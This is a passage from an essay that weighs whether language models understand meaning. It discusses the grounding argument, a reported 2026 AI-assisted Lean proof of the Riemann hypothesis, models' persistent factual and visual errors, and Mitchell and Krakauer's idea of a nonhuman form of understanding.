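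The third charge concerns the definition of meaning. If meaning requires something outside language and the training data contain only language, the conclusion follows without any experiment. Gyges points out that on other theories, meaning lies at least partly in how people use words or in the inferences that words allow, so text could teach some of it. Someone who rejects Bender and Koller's definition therefore has no reason to accept their conclusion, though this doesn't show that the definition is wrong. Counting errors won't settle which definition is better.

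### The Riemann proof as evidence

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's Claude models had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, limits how fast the error can grow in a simple estimate of the number of primes below a given number. For example, there are 78,498 primes below a million, and the estimate is off by about 130.

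Aaronson (2026) used the label ironically in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, and then had to add a note for readers who thought he was insulting the models. The proof consists of 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a program checks every step. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the organization behind Lean and the Mathlib Initiative confirmed the proof the next day. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) hopes that the proof will persuade people who think AI is "just autocompleting like a spell check".

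Nobody had published a proof for the model to repeat, and text that merely resembles mathematics doesn't pass the checker. So the result is very hard to reconcile with the Markovian claim, or with the claim that the models fail on anything unfamiliar.

A critic's best reply is that the model guessed and Lean determined which guesses were right. Such feedback does help a great deal. Suppose, for illustration, that a proof takes 1,000 steps, with ten options at each step and only one that works. Guessing the whole proof blindly would take around 10¹⁰⁰⁰ attempts, but a search with a checker that immediately rejected each wrong option would need at most 10,000 guesses. Lean does less than this imaginary checker. It rejects steps that don't follow but accepts any valid step, including endlessly many that don't lead to a proof, so something else has to choose which valid steps to take.

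Some of that direction came from Alpöge. He has said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", which implies that he contributed more earlier on. Outsiders can't tell exactly who did what, so it's harder to say how much the model did by itself, but that uncertainty isn't evidence that it was reciting.

The proof does nothing to refute the original grounding argument. Gyges lists automatic theorem provers among the tools that developers now use in training. Their verdicts resemble the unit tests that Bender and Koller accepted as partial grounding, so the 2020 claim does not cover a model trained with them. Mathematics is also unusual because people learn about most of its objects through words and symbols. Gyges remarks that nobody learns group theory by touching a symmetry, and concludes that form can carry meaning. A critic can accept this for mathematics and still deny it for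 physical objects such as coconuts.

Some philosophers object to the proof on other grounds. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that people should be able to grasp, share and learn from a proof. The number theorist Kevin Buzzard, whom McBurnett quotes, says that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". This complaint is about what people have gained from the proof. It would also apply to a human mathematician who produced an unreadable proof, and nobody would call that mathematician a parrot for doing so.

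The complaint also suggests testing whether the model can explain why the theorem is true, briefly enough for experts to use the idea elsewhere. The evidence so far is mixed at best. Alpöge first said the written version was more than 250,000 pages long, then admitted that he was joking and that it has about 60,000. According to Landymore, Alpöge also said that he couldn't produce anything readable and had made the Lean version long on purpose. Its length is therefore poor evidence about how the model works. A mathematician who announced a separate proof at about the same time needed fewer than 1,000 pages.

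### Proofs and careless mistakes

In the same month, GPT-6.2 Astra still gave a wrong answer, rather than declining to answer, on 59% of the factual questions it couldn't answer correctly, and the best models on "Humanity's First Exam" still made mistakes on questions about coffee mugs. Critics argue that anyone able to prove the Riemann hypothesis can count mugs, so whatever produced the proof can't be much like a mathematician's mind.

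Their opponents reply that these results come from different systems under different conditions. The proof took a long collaboration with a checker that rejected every mistake, while the factual test recorded a model's unaided answers. Most of the exam errors involved vision, and the willingness to guess varies so much between companies that it probably reflects how they train their models. On this view, a model can be bad at recalling facts, and guess when it doesn't know them, and still be able to do mathematics.

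The successes seem to be concentrated where a program can mark the answer, as in mathematics and coding, and a more careful critic would point this out. Both views predict this pattern, because developers can reward correct answers most easily in those fields, so any system that learns from rewards should improve there first. Results from fields without automatic marking, on problems unlike those in the training data, would separate the two views better. Explaining the Riemann proof to a number theorist is a good example, because no program can certify that the explanation helped.

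*The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) describes human understanding as relying on concepts, compact mental models of causes that people can build from little data. For example, Kepler's ellipses replaced Ptolemy's elaborate system of circles upon circles, and Newton then explained the ellipses by gravity. Language models instead draw on enormous numbers of correlations. The paper treats the unpredictable errors of earlier AI systems, such as translation and self-driving programs, as key signs that they lacked understanding, and notes that language models still make errors that people wouldn't. It warns that a large enough model might pass almost any test by using correlations that the testers hadn't noticed.

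But Mitchell and Krakauer also ask whether it would still make sense to call such correlations "spurious" if they produced abilities equivalent to human understanding, or abilities that people don't have. They suggest that this might be "a new, nonhuman form of understanding", and compare the possible forms to species in a zoo, each suited to different problems. In Nautilus' *Does GPT-4 really understand what we're saying?* (2023), Krakauer answered the title question "Yes and no", and doubted that the two sides meant the same thing by understanding. In a 2022 survey that Mitchell and Krakauer cite, 51% of 480 language researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could in principle understand language in some nontrivial sense, and 49% disagreed.

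This view accounts for the results of 2026 more easily than either of the others. A system that works differently from a person should have different strengths, and problems that are easy for it need not be easy for us. But almost any mix of strengths and weaknesses would fit this view, so it is informative only if its supporters can predict which problems will be hard for which kind of mind.

Mitchell and Krakauer did offer one such forecast, expecting large statistical models to do best on problems that require huge amounts of recorded knowledge, and people to keep the advantage where knowledge is limited and the causal mechanisms are strong. Open problems in mathematics aren't about causes, but they seem closer to the second group because the knowledge needed to solve them doesn't yet exist and has to come from a long chain of reasoning. If so, Mitchell and Krakauer put the boundary in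 the wrong place. They may still be right that a boundary exists, but nobody has yet located it precisely enough to predict that a system could help prove the Riemann hypothesis before it could reliably count mugs.
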